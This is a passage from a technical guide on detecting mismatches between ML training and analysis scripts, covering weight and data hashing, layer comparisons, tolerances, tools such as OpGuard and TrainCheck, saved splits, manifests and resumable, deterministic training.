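    return hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()

def weight_hash(model):
    parts = []
    for name, t in sorted(model.state_dict().items()):
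        raw = t.cpu().contiguous().reshape(-1).view(torch.uint8)
        parts.append(name + sha(raw.numpy().tobytes()))
    return sha("".join(parts).encode())
```

Hashing the checkpoint file is less useful than hashing the weights in memory, because a script can change the weights after loading them, and the same weights saved in two formats give different file hashes.

If the weights loaded by the two scripts have equal hashes, the scripts are using the same checkpoint at the same stored precision, and no interpretability library has altered the weights in only one of them. Settings stored elsewhere, such as training mode or the epsilon in layer normalisation, can still differ. If the hashes differ, comparing the weights tensor by tensor narrows the search. A mismatch in every tensor suggests the wrong checkpoint or a change of precision, while a mismatch in only a few suggests folding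 or a layer that the loading code skipped.

If the loading code skips a layer, that layer keeps its random starting weights, which look like any others. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language model training. The system fills every parameter with NaN ("not a number") before loading, so any skipped parameter is obvious. It found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent.

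Hashing the weights again after the analysis is useful because a different hash means that the script changed the model, for example by updating batch normalisation averages in training mode.

### 2. Compare the examples in order, then sorted

This function returns one hash that depends on the order of the examples and one that does not:

```python
def data_hashes(examples):
    ids = [sha(repr(x).encode()) for x in examples]
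    ordered = sha("".join(ids).encode())
    in_any_order = sha("".join(sorted(ids)).encode())
    return ordered, in_any_order
```

| Ordered hashes | Sorted hashes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Same examples in the same order |
| Different | Equal | Same examples in a different order |
| Different | Different | Different examples |

If both scripts use the same examples in the same order, splitting, sampling and shuffling are ruled out as causes. If the examples match but their order differs, the order can explain the gap only if it affects the result, for instance by changing which examples share a batch or by misaligning them with a separate list of labels. If the examples differ, the next thing to check is how many the scripts share. When each script uses 200 examples from a pool of 10,000, an overlap of about four suggests independent samples, while an overlap of 199 suggests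 that one script dropped or replaced an example.

The hashing code should run after the data loader, so that the hashes cover what the model receives. Each hashed item should contain the example itself, because the same position number can refer to different examples in two lists. The item should also be a plain Python list or tuple. PyTorch abbreviates long tensors when it prints them, so hashing the printed text could give two different sequences the same hash.

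The same check should also be run on input–label pairs. If the two scripts' sorted hashes match for the inputs alone but not for the pairs, the scripts have attached different labels to the same inputs.

### 3. Run one stored batch through both models

Both scripts should now load the same batch from a file, including any padding mask, and record the output of every layer. The stored batch bypasses each script's data loading, so a difference must come from the model's computation. The first layer with a difference larger than rounding error usually indicates the cause:

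| First difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Position numbers or a different scaling of the embeddings |
| Dropout or batch normalisation | Training mode |
| Layer normalisation | A different epsilon |
| Attention | A missing mask or different attention settings |
| Tiny differences from the first matrix multiplication | Rounding |

If every layer matches, the two scripts perform the same computation on that batch. Other batches may still differ, because software sometimes uses a different routine for long sequences. Wen and colleagues therefore test each range of lengths that uses separate code. An analysis script should be tested on at least a batch of short sequences, a batch of long sequences and a batch with as few examples as its final one.

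#### Choosing a tolerance

Token numbers and labels have to match exactly. Activations need a tolerance unless the hardware, software and batch size are all the same. Wen and colleagues base theirs on measured noise. They compare gradients *g* with reference gradients *g*<sub>ref</sub> using

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*<sub>ref</sub>‖/‖*g*<sub>ref</sub>‖

and report a fault if

*s* > 4 max(*F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub>)

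*F*<sub>1</sub> is the value of *s* between two runs of an unchanged setup. *F*<sub>2</sub> is its value between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the reference code. If *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.0001 and *F*<sub>2</sub> is 0.003, the limit is 0.012.

The same formula works for activations, with two changes. If both scripts use 32-bit numbers, rerunning one of them with another batch size gives a more suitable measure of noise than *F*<sub>2</sub>, which would allow differences far larger than their rounding errors. It also helps to calculate *s* separately for each example and look at the largest value. If one of 100,000 equally long activation vectors comes from the wrong sentence and is unrelated to the correct one, *s* is about 1.4 for that example but only √(2/100,000), or 0.0045, for the whole set, which is below the limit of 0.012.

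A researcher can test the tolerance by deliberately adding a fault, such as leaving dropout on in one script, and checking that the comparison fails. Wen and colleagues do this wherever a tolerance could hide a fault.

### 4. Calculate the metric from the same outputs

One script should save its outputs and labels for the whole test set, and both scripts should then calculate the metric from that file. Any difference between the two results can only come from the metric code. For example, one function might average over batches and the other over examples, or only one might count padding.

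If the two results agree, the researcher can shuffle the saved rows, keeping each output with its label, and calculate the metric again. A change larger than rounding error means the code depends on the order of the examples. This test would reveal the bug in the accuracy function from the PyTorch forum, which counted only the final batch, even if both scripts used that function.

When the metric is a probe's accuracy, calculating it involves training the probe, so both scripts need the same saved split and the same starting probe weights.

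If the scripts pass every comparison but still produce different numbers, the complete scripts must do something that the separate tests don't cover. One possibility is that a script reads old activations from a cache.

### 5. Recompute a loss from the training log

The comparisons so far show only that the scripts agree with each other. Both could load the same wrong checkpoint or use the same wrong split. Recomputing a loss that the training script logged at the intended checkpoint, and comparing the two values, tests the scripts against the original run.

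A validation loss is the best value to reproduce, because training scripts normally calculate it in evaluation mode on a fixed set of examples. A logged training loss is harder to reproduce because it usually comes from a single batch, with dropout on and the weights from before that batch's update. The checkpoint saved after update 3,000 therefore corresponds to the loss for batch 3,001.

If the recomputed loss matches the logged loss, the weights, examples, computation and loss function are probably the ones used in training. Later parts of the analysis, such as a probe, could still contain errors. If the losses don't match but the two scripts agree, then probably either both scripts have the same fault or the log is from another run.

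### Two controls

Repeating the analysis with the same seed should give the same result, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, some random choice has no seed or the rounding varies enough to change the result.

The other control changes only the analysis seed. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and five seeds give a standard deviation of *σ*. Scores from two new seeds should then differ by more than about 3.9*σ* only one time in 20, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a larger gap between the scripts. A smaller gap doesn't prove that both scripts are correct, since the noise can hide a fault. If a new seed changes nothing, either the analysis makes no random choices or the seed never reaches the random number generator.

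### The procedure applied to a redrawn split

In the modular-addition experiment, an analysis script that draws its own training set gets the following results for a checkpoint that has only memorised:

| Check | Result | Exposes the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights | Equal | No |
| Hash the full list of 12,769 pairs | Equal | No |
| Hash the 3,830 training pairs | Different, even when sorted | Yes |
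| Run a stored batch | Same outputs | No |
| Calculate the metric from stored outputs | Same value | No |
| Recompute the training loss | 3.31, but 0.000001 in the log | Yes |
| Repeat with the same seed | 30.6% training accuracy again | No |
| Change the analysis seed | 30.6%, give or take 0.6 points | No |

Comparing the examples catches the fault only if the researcher hashes the training and test sets separately. Counting the pairs shared by the two training sets would then suggest that the scripts drew the sets independently. Changing the analysis seed would be misleading here, because every new split gives nearly the same wrong accuracy.

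If nobody saved the original split, the logged loss is the only check in the table that can reveal the error. It also works on the final checkpoint if the tolerance is tight enough. Redrawing the split nearly doubles the training loss at that checkpoint, but both values are so small that a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 would accept the wrong one.

### OpGuard

Comparing layers one by one is difficult for a large training run, which performs millions of operations across many GPUs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates the comparison for runs at ByteDance. The tool finds the first matched operation at which two runs' tensors are not bitwise identical, and engineers then examine that operation.

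OpGuard first runs both programs briefly to find the operations they share, such as attention or layer normalisation. During the full runs, it records a 32-bit fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs. To make a fingerprint, it cuts the tensor's bytes into 32-bit words and combines them with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. In the tool's usual mode, training takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long, whereas saving every tensor would make training about 3,000 times slower.

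The two logs rarely line up entry by entry, because one program may merge two operations or run them in a different order. OpGuard first looks for anchors, operations that appear in both logs and that it cannot confuse with others nearby. Between anchors, it finds the best match that keeps operations in order. If *D*(*u*, *v*) is the best score for matching the first *u* operations in one log with the first *v* in the other, then

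*D*(*u*, *v*) = max{*D*(*u* − 1, *v* − 1) + match score, *D*(*u* − 1, *v*) + gap, *D*(*u*, *v* − 1) + gap}

where the gap score is a penalty for leaving an operation unmatched. For example, suppose one log contains "dispatch, normalise, experts, combine" and the other merges "normalise" with a change of number format. OpGuard can leave "normalise" unmatched and pair the other three. If the tensors agree at "dispatch" and "experts" but not at "combine", it reports "combine".

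Exact comparison works only if harmless variation is controlled. OpGuard gives both runs the same seeds, data order and library routines, and fixes the order in which GPUs add their partial sums. By design, it does not control variation from custom code or the timing of operations, and Zhou and colleagues treat a difference from these sources as a bug. This standard is strict, since a custom routine that adds numbers in a varying order can be accurate enough for its purpose and still fail.

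In all 20 production failures studied, the first difference was in the faulty operation or the next one to use its output. One model's loss was the same as a correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. A log with four decimal places would probably have shown no difference. Engineers had spent five days on the problem. The cause was a seven-year-old PyTorch routine in which parallel operations could interfere with each other, and finding it with OpGuard took about 15 minutes.

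For the 11 failures with good records, manual diagnosis took between four hours and 14 days, compared with 5 to 30 minutes using OpGuard. This somewhat overstates OpGuard's advantage, because the manual times start when someone opened a ticket, while the OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent examining its results and exclude the time needed to rerun training.

Zhou and colleagues also applied OpGuard to ten problems in open-source software and located eight precisely. A separate mode found 21 faulty machines that had passed their manufacturers' health checks.

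The OpGuard paper argues that numerical tolerances are unreliable, because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but serious in a normalisation constant. When a tolerance replaced its controls on harmless variation, OpGuard found the exact location of 10 of the 20 failures with a tolerance of 0.00001 and 7 with 0.001. The test both removed the controls and added a tolerance, so it doesn't measure the effect of the tolerance alone.

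*TTrace* (2025) presents a similar tool that bases its tolerance on a mathematical bound for rounding error. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it detected 11 of the 20 failures but narrowed their location only to about seven parts of the model on average. They had to adapt the tool because it was designed to use a reference run on one GPU, which only four of the failures had.

OpGuard is poorly suited to finding shuffling faults. It gives both runs the same data order before comparing them, which could remove the fault. Swapping two rows of a tensor also doesn't change its XOR fingerprint or a sorted hash. In one open-source case, faulty preprocessing changed the model's inputs, so the runs already differed at the first operation OpGuard could compare. Researchers should therefore compare the two runs' examples before using a tool like this.

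### TrainCheck

OpGuard needs a second run for comparison. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called TrainCheck, which instead learns rules from training programs that work correctly and checks whether a new program breaks them. One such rule is that an optimiser step should change the model's weights.

TrainCheck generates rules from a few general templates, such as that two values are always equal or that one function call always contains another. It then looks for conditions under which each rule holds in the healthy runs, and discards the rule if it can't find any. All the rules in the study came from runs with at most four GPUs and 100 training iterations.

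Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one iteration of the faulty code running. Methods that watch for unusual losses, accuracies or gradients together detected two. The 18 included an error that made data-loading workers share a seed and fetch identical data, and another that left dropout on in attention code during evaluation. TrainCheck also helped to find six new bugs.

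TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, a function saved incorrect weights to a checkpoint, and an analysis script that loaded the checkpoint would inherit them. TrainCheck doesn't track local variables inside such a function. In the other, a program miscalculated the number of steps and stopped training early.

When TrainCheck learned from five or six similar programs, fewer than 2% of its rules raised false alarms. A user may still have many warnings to read. In one case, rules from a single example program produced 100 warnings, of which 52 were relevant.

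TrainCheck would probably miss a redrawn split or a changed data order, because each script behaves normally on its own and the fault can be detected only by comparing them.

### Checkpoints without records

If nobody kept the split, data order or training log, the checkpoint may still contain evidence of its training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on recently. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this tendency to check developers' claims about how they trained a model. They call a method for proving such claims a Proof-of-Training-Data.

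For a passage *d* and checkpoint *W<sub>i</sub>*, they define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W<sub>i</sub>*) = average validation loss − loss on *d*

and measure its increase since the previous checkpoint:

Δ*M* = *M*(*d*, *W<sub>i</sub>*) − *M*(*d*, *W<sub>i−1</sub>*)

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.20 while the loss on one passage falls from 3.29 to 3.14. Memorisation, the validation loss minus the passage's loss, rises from 0.01 to 0.06, so Δ*M* is 0.05. The subtraction removes the model's general improvement.

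Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's memorisation of each 1,000-step segment of training data peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. The pattern disappeared when they grouped the passages by a different random order. They found the same effect in Pythia models, and it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

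To decide between two possible data orders for a Pythia checkpoint, a researcher could therefore take the passages that each order places in the preceding 1,000 steps and compare their average Δ*M*. The correct order should give the higher value. The same test might also help settle which dataset was used to train `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, and it would take much less compute than retraining because it only requires running the existing checkpoints.

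A second test estimates how much of the claimed data the model skipped. It finds the value of Δ*M* below which the lowest 10% of validation passages fall, then calculates

*λ* = (share of claimed passages below that value)/(share of validation passages below it)

If 1% of the claimed passages are below the threshold, *λ* is 0.01/0.10, so training skipped at most about 10% of them. For passages the model was never trained on, *λ* should be near 1. In the GPT-2 experiments, testing only 1% of the passages was enough to distinguish complete segments from ones missing 5% of their data. A high value doesn't prove that data is missing, so Choi and colleagues recommend retraining any suspicious segment to check.

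Both tests need a list of candidate passages, validation data that the model has not read and a slightly earlier checkpoint. They can place a passage between two checkpoints, but they can't recover the order of batches within that interval or identify training data missing from the list. The effect also weakens near the end of training, when updates are smaller. Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and they note that models trained for many epochs, such as image classifiers, may need a different version of the tests.

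The modular-addition network is one of these, because it trains on every training pair in each epoch. A simpler test should work at a checkpoint that has only memorised, since the loss is almost zero on training pairs and much higher on the others:

```python
order = losses.argsort()        # one loss for each of the 12,769 pairs
likely_train = order[:3830]
```

A large jump in the sorted losses near position 3,830 would support the result. The method would be much less reliable at the final checkpoint, where both groups have losses near zero. But the split stays the same throughout a run, so a researcher could recover it from a memorised checkpoint and use it for all the others.

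## How to keep training and analysis code consistent

Saving the train-test split when training begins is much easier than recovering it later from the model's losses. One script writes the identifiers of the training and test examples to a file, and every other script reads that file. This prevents the most damaging mismatch, in which an analysis script draws a new split and tests the model on examples it was trained on.

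Saving only the seed may not be enough to recreate a data split, though users are sometimes told that it is. In *What is the proper way to train a model*, a thread on the forum for Lightning, a framework for organising PyTorch code, a user wanted to train on one part of a dataset and test on the rest two days later. The user suggested saving the indices of the split, but the reply was that a seed written into the code would be enough and would "always create the exact same split".

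The posted code comes closer to this than most, because it gives the split its own generator, which random draws elsewhere in the program can't affect. But the split still depends on the number of images, their order, the sizes of the two parts and the version of PyTorch. The example divides 60,000 images into 55,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. If someone added one image and kept the same seed, about 92% of the new validation set would come from the old training set.

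An identifier should stay with its example when the list changes order. A dataset's own ID numbers usually work, and so does a hash of each example's text if no two examples have the same text.

### One data module for both scripts

These two scripts seem to make the same split:

```python
# train.py
torch.manual_seed(42)
model = Net()
order = torch.randperm(10_000)
train, test = order[:8_000], order[8_000:]

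# analyse.py
torch.manual_seed(42)
model = load_model("step3000.pt")
order = torch.randperm(10_000)
train, test = order[:8_000], order[8_000:]
```

`Net()` draws random numbers for its weights and `load_model` may not, so the two orders can differ. In this version, a separate script makes the split once, and both scripts import the same code to read it:

```python
# make_split.py, run once
ids = sorted(row["id"] for row in read_rows("sentences.jsonl"))
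random.Random(1).shuffle(ids)
with open("split.json", "x") as f:
    json.dump({"train": ids[:8_000], "test": ids[8_000:]}, f)

# data.py, imported by train.py and analyse.py
def load_split():
    rows = {row["id"]: row for row in read_rows("sentences.jsonl")}
    with open("split.json") as f:
        split = json.load(f)
    return {part: [rows[i] for i in ids] for part, ids in split.items()}
```

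The `"x"` makes Python stop with an error if `split.json` already exists, so running the script again can't overwrite the split. `rows[i]` also raises an error if an example has disappeared from the dataset.

The shared module should also contain any other code that changes the model's input, such as tokenising, padding and cropping. Sharing this code keeps the two scripts consistent with each other, but not necessarily with an old checkpoint. If someone changes the tokeniser settings in `data.py` after training, both scripts will use the new settings, and the results for the old checkpoint will be wrong.

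The simplest way to order evaluation data is to leave it unshuffled. The Kempner Institute's *Stateful dataloader* describes training code that never shuffles its evaluation set and reads all of it from the start each time. An analysis script that does the same doesn't have to reproduce a random sample or a shuffled order.

### A generator for each purpose

Scripts still need random numbers for starting weights, dropout, batch order and analysis samples. If one generator supplies them all, adding a layer to the model can change the batch order. Separate generators prevent this:

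```python
torch.manual_seed(2)                            # starting weights
model = Net()
torch.manual_seed(5)                            # dropout
order_rng = torch.Generator().manual_seed(3)    # batch order
loader = DataLoader(train, batch_size=32, shuffle=True, generator=order_rng)

sample_rng = np.random.default_rng(4)           # analysis sample
```

PyTorch's standard layers draw both their starting weights and their dropout masks from the global generator, so the code seeds it twice, once for each. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where they varied each source of randomness separately. The two seeds should differ, because PyTorch generators of the same type produce the same numbers from the same seed.

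### Labels and identifiers beside the activations

To prevent labels from slipping out of line with activations, a script can collect both in the same loop and save them in one file:

```python
ids, labels, acts = [], [], []
for batch in loader:                            # any order will do
    ids += batch["id"]
    labels += batch["label"].tolist()
    acts.append(get_activations(model, batch["text"]))
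torch.save({"ids": ids, "labels": labels, "acts": torch.cat(acts)}, "layer14.pt")
```

With the identifiers, a later script can join the activations to other information, such as sentence length, without relying on row numbers. It can also apply a saved split for the probe.

Existing data loaders may drop the identifiers. MaxText, Google's open-source code for training language models in JAX, has a loader for the OLMo models' training data that reads each example with its identifier and the number of the file it came from. By default, a later step discards both and keeps only what the model needs for training. Researchers who use this loader to record activations need to turn that step off or change it to keep the identifiers.

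### A manifest that the code checks

A saved split is of little use if the dataset has changed, and a correct script can still load the wrong model under the right name, as happened with `pythia-14m`. A manifest makes both faults detectable. This one is for an invented project that fine-tunes that model on 10,000 sentences (real hashes are longer):

```json
{
  "dataset": {"file": "sentences.jsonl", "sha256": "9f2c41d0"},
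  "split": {"file": "split.json", "sha256": "41ab7e93"},
  "weights": {"file": "step3000.pt", "sha256": "d2580b6a"},
  "seeds": {"split": 1, "init": 2, "order": 3, "dropout": 5},
  "base_model": {"name": "EleutherAI/pythia-14m", "revision": "c07d15fe"},
  "code_commit": "7be3f0a2",
  "versions": {"python": "3.12.4", "torch": "2.13.0", "numpy": "2.2.6"},
  "hardware": "1 x A100",
  "batch_size": 32,
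  "num_workers": 2,
  "test_loss": 0.2143071
}
```

The model revision is a commit hash, which, unlike the branch name `step3000`, identifies one fixed version of the files. The code commit identifies the version of the project's own code, but it is misleading if the training run used uncommitted edits. The training script should therefore stop if Git reports uncommitted changes.

The analysis script should check the hashes itself, since few people will compare them by eye:

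```python
m = json.load(open("manifest.json"))
for part in ("dataset", "split", "weights"):
    data = open(m[part]["file"], "rb").read()
    if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != m[part]["sha256"]:
        raise ValueError(m[part]["file"] + " has changed")
```

It can then save a copy of the manifest beside its results, with its own seeds and code commit added.

#### The FedGrok release

*Federated grokking*, a 2026 release, applies these ideas to 36,298 checkpoint files from 664 training runs. The FedGrok project tests whether networks still grok when several clients train copies on their own data and a server averages the weights. Some of its networks are one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113.

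Each run's name is a hash of its full configuration. Changing any setting, including the seed, produces a new name, so runs with different settings don't end up in the same folder. A table lists the settings and results of 1,685 runs, including many without saved checkpoints, and a manifest shows which archive contains each group of runs. Users can check that the archives downloaded intact using a file of SHA-256 checksums. Eleven runs from a superseded batch are in a separate folder with a warning not to analyse them.

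A configuration hash covers only what is in the configuration. If the configuration leaves out the code version, a run repeated with the same settings after a bug fix will get the same name as the original.

The checksums cover the 16 archives, not the individual checkpoints, so they would not reveal a fault like the one in the `pythia-2.8b` repository, where checkpoints from different steps contained the same weights. Listing a weight hash for each checkpoint would expose this fault, because the same hash would appear at every step.

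The release also does not list the training pairs among its archives' contents. A researcher who needs a run's split may have to rebuild it from the seed with the project's code, unless the run specifications in the code repository include the split.

In September 2026, the maintainers moved the archives into new folders, so the old paths stopped working. This is inconvenient but safe, because a script that uses an old path fails with an error instead of loading a different model.

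### Resuming a training run exactly

Weights are enough for analysing a checkpoint, but continuing the run that produced it takes more:

```python
torch.save({
    "model": model.state_dict(),
    "optimizer": optimizer.state_dict(),
    "scheduler": scheduler.state_dict(),        # learning rate
    "loader": loader.state_dict(),              # needs StatefulDataLoader
    "python_rng": random.getstate(),
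    "numpy_rng": np.random.get_state(),
    "torch_rng": torch.get_rng_state(),
    "cuda_rng": torch.cuda.get_rng_state_all(),
    "order_rng": order_rng.get_state(),
    "step": step,
}, path)
```

Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradients. If a restarted run begins with empty averages, its first update moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradients are. If the random number generator states aren't restored, dropout switches off different units than it would have in an uninterrupted run, and if the data loader's position isn't restored, the run may repeat batches.

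*Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes DETrain, a tool that finds and saves this missing state automatically. According to the paper, the checkpoint functions built into PyTorch and TensorFlow at the time saved little besides the weights. DETrain saves the number of completed epochs rather than the whole shuffled dataset, and when a run resumes, it repeats only the shuffles from those epochs.

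Xu and colleagues also found that a fixed seed did not make training repeatable when several threads shared a random number generator, because the numbers each example received for dropout depended on which thread reached the generator first. In one TensorFlow program, two runs with the same seed produced networks with 28% and 48% accuracy on images altered to fool them. DETrain solves this by giving each example its own generator, seeded from the epoch and the example's identifier. The researchers trained each of 29 models twice from the beginning and four more times from a checkpoint, and all six runs of each model ended with the same weights.

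PyTorch users can save a loader's position with `StatefulDataLoader`, a replacement for the ordinary data loader. According to PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader*, the loader records how many batches it has produced and, by default, skips that many when it restarts. It tracks its own worker processes but not the separate training processes on different GPUs, so each training process has to save its own loader state.

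An example in PyTorch's *stateful dataloader tutorial* saves the loader's state after three batches, reloads it and gets the same remaining batches as before. This works with either zero or two workers, but the batches differ between the two settings. A resumed run therefore needs the same number of workers as the original, which is why the sample manifest records that number. Users should also check that their training code saves the loader state, since the Kempner Institute's code, for example, does so only if the user turns this on.

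To test resumption, a researcher can train for 200 steps without stopping, then repeat the run but restart the program after step 100. The final weights from both runs should have the same hash. Bouthillier and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they interrupted a run after every epoch and trained with other seeds before resuming it. This would expose any state that the program had kept in memory instead of saving. Their tests uncovered many bugs.

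### Computing the data order from a counter

A loader can also compute which example belongs at any position, using only the seed and a counter. blox's *Checkpointable Training on Google Colab*, a tutorial for a small JAX library, counts the examples read since training began. If the count is *g* and the dataset has *N* examples, the next example is at

epoch = ⌊*g*/*N*⌋, position = *g* mod *N*

with both numbered from 0. A shuffling function then turns the seed, epoch and position into an index in the original dataset, without building the whole shuffled list. With 60,000 images and batches of 128, the count is 128,000 after 1,000 steps, so the next image is at position 8,000 of epoch 2.

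This approach suits interpretability research well because an analysis script can find the data the model was trained on at any step. With a saved loader state, the script can only continue from the step at which the state was saved.

The two approaches also differ when the batch size changes. Grain, a data-loading library for JAX, saves the loader's state in a small file with the checkpoint. MaxText's *Grain pipeline* warns that this state counts batches, so a new batch size makes the run skip or repeat data. For instance, a run that resumed with batches of 64 after 1,000 batches of 32 would start at example 64,000 instead of 32,000. The counter in the blox tutorial would still be correct because it counts examples.

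A computed data order can still change if the code that computes it changes. MaxText's OLMo loader computes each example from the seed, the step and the number of machines reading data, so adding machines changes which examples share a batch. It also shuffles with NumPy's newer `Generator`, which may produce different numbers in a later version. When a run resumes from a saved Grain state, Grain compares descriptions of the old and new data sources, which should reveal a different dataset but not a different version of NumPy. If the training script logs the example identifiers in, say, every thousandth batch, researchers can check the order against them.

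### What deterministic settings guarantee

`torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use routines that give the same result each time for the same inputs. If an operation is known to vary between runs and has no such routine, PyTorch raises an error. The guarantee holds only within the same PyTorch version and platform. Results can still change with batch size, and the setting does not correct a wrong data split.

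The setting matters more for training than for analysis. The four attention routines PyTorch lists are all deterministic when a model only processes inputs, but three of them can give different results from run to run when they calculate gradients, unless the setting is on.

Using the setting in only one script can create a mismatch. It disables the attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library, even in code that calculates no gradients. If the training script used that routine, an analysis script with the setting on will use another one, and the two scripts' activations may differ by rounding error. With `warn_only=True`, PyTorch warns once about attention routines whose results can vary between runs, but continues to use them.

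DETrain's tests give a rough idea of the slowdown. Training took about 15% longer on average in PyTorch and 46% longer in TensorFlow. Two older image models, AlexNet and VGG, took about twice as long in PyTorch, mainly because of deterministic cuDNN routines, while two other models ran slightly faster. These times include saving DETrain's checkpoints and come from one server with an Nvidia P100, so a short timing test would be a better guide for a new project.

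### A test that reloads the checkpoint

People forget to update manifests and import shared modules, so a project also needs a test that runs automatically whenever someone changes the code:

```python
def test_reload():
    m = json.load(open("manifest.json"))
    model = load_model(m["weights"]["file"]).eval()
    loss = mean_loss(model, load_split()["test"], m["batch_size"])
    assert math.isclose(loss, m["test_loss"], rel_tol=1e-4)
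```

When the training script saves the checkpoint, it calculates `test_loss` in evaluation mode on the whole test set and records it to at least seven digits. The test should load the model and data with the analysis script's functions, so that it checks the code the analysis uses.

The tolerance is relative, at one part in 10,000, because a fixed tolerance could hide a redrawn split when the loss is close to zero. Also running the same check on the training examples makes a redrawn split easier to detect.

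The loss test cannot find a fault in saved activations. To check those, researchers can choose 50 stored identifiers at random, run the model on those examples again and compare the new activations with the saved ones. If a quarter of the rows were out of place, checking 50 rows would miss the fault only about once in two million tests, while checking 10 would miss it about 6% of the time.

### The objection to fixed seeds

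Bouthillier and colleagues argue that fixing seeds hides variation. Results that share an arbitrary choice, such as one split, are correlated, so averaging more of them helps less than it seems to. If a single result has variance *V* and the average correlation between results is *ρ*, the average of *k* results has variance

*V*/*k* + (*k* − 1)*ρV*/*k*

The first term shrinks as *k* grows, but the second approaches *ρV*. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 results has a variance of 0.505*V*, slightly more than the 0.5*V* from averaging two independent results.

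They measured the effect on five machine learning tasks. When they varied only the starting weights, 100 training runs were equivalent to at most about 2 independent runs. When they varied everything except the search for good training settings, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. They recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

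This is a good argument against basing a finding on one seed, but not against recording seeds. In their own study, they had to control every seed strictly, because they could measure the effect of one source of variation only by holding the others fixed. Before the main experiments, they ran each of five seeds five times for every source to check that the results repeated. They never got repeatable results for one task, image segmentation, so they had to measure the remaining noise instead.

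Their advice to use several random splits works when researchers retrain the model on each new split. If they redraw the model's own split for a saved checkpoint, they mix its training and test data. Redrawing a probe's split is safer because the script trains a new probe each time, though the script should save every split it uses.

A project can use one recorded seed to check that its scripts are consistent, then measure every checkpoint with the same list of five or ten analysis seeds. Choosing the list in advance and reporting every result prevents anyone from picking the most favourable seed afterwards.

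### A minimum for a small project

One person who fine-tunes a model and trains probes on it needs only a few files and habits:

- a file of identifiers for each split, which scripts read and never redraw
- one data module that every script imports
- separate seeds for the split, starting weights, batch order and analysis
- activations in the same file as their identifiers and labels
- a manifest with hashes of the data and split, the model revision, the code commit, the seeds and the library versions
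- an automatic test that reloads the checkpoint and reproduces its recorded loss
- at least five analysis seeds for any result that goes into a paper

If time is short, the saved split and the reload test should come first, because a wrong split does the most damage and the test can reveal many of the other faults. Loader states and deterministic settings can wait until someone needs to resume a training run or compare two runs bit by bit.
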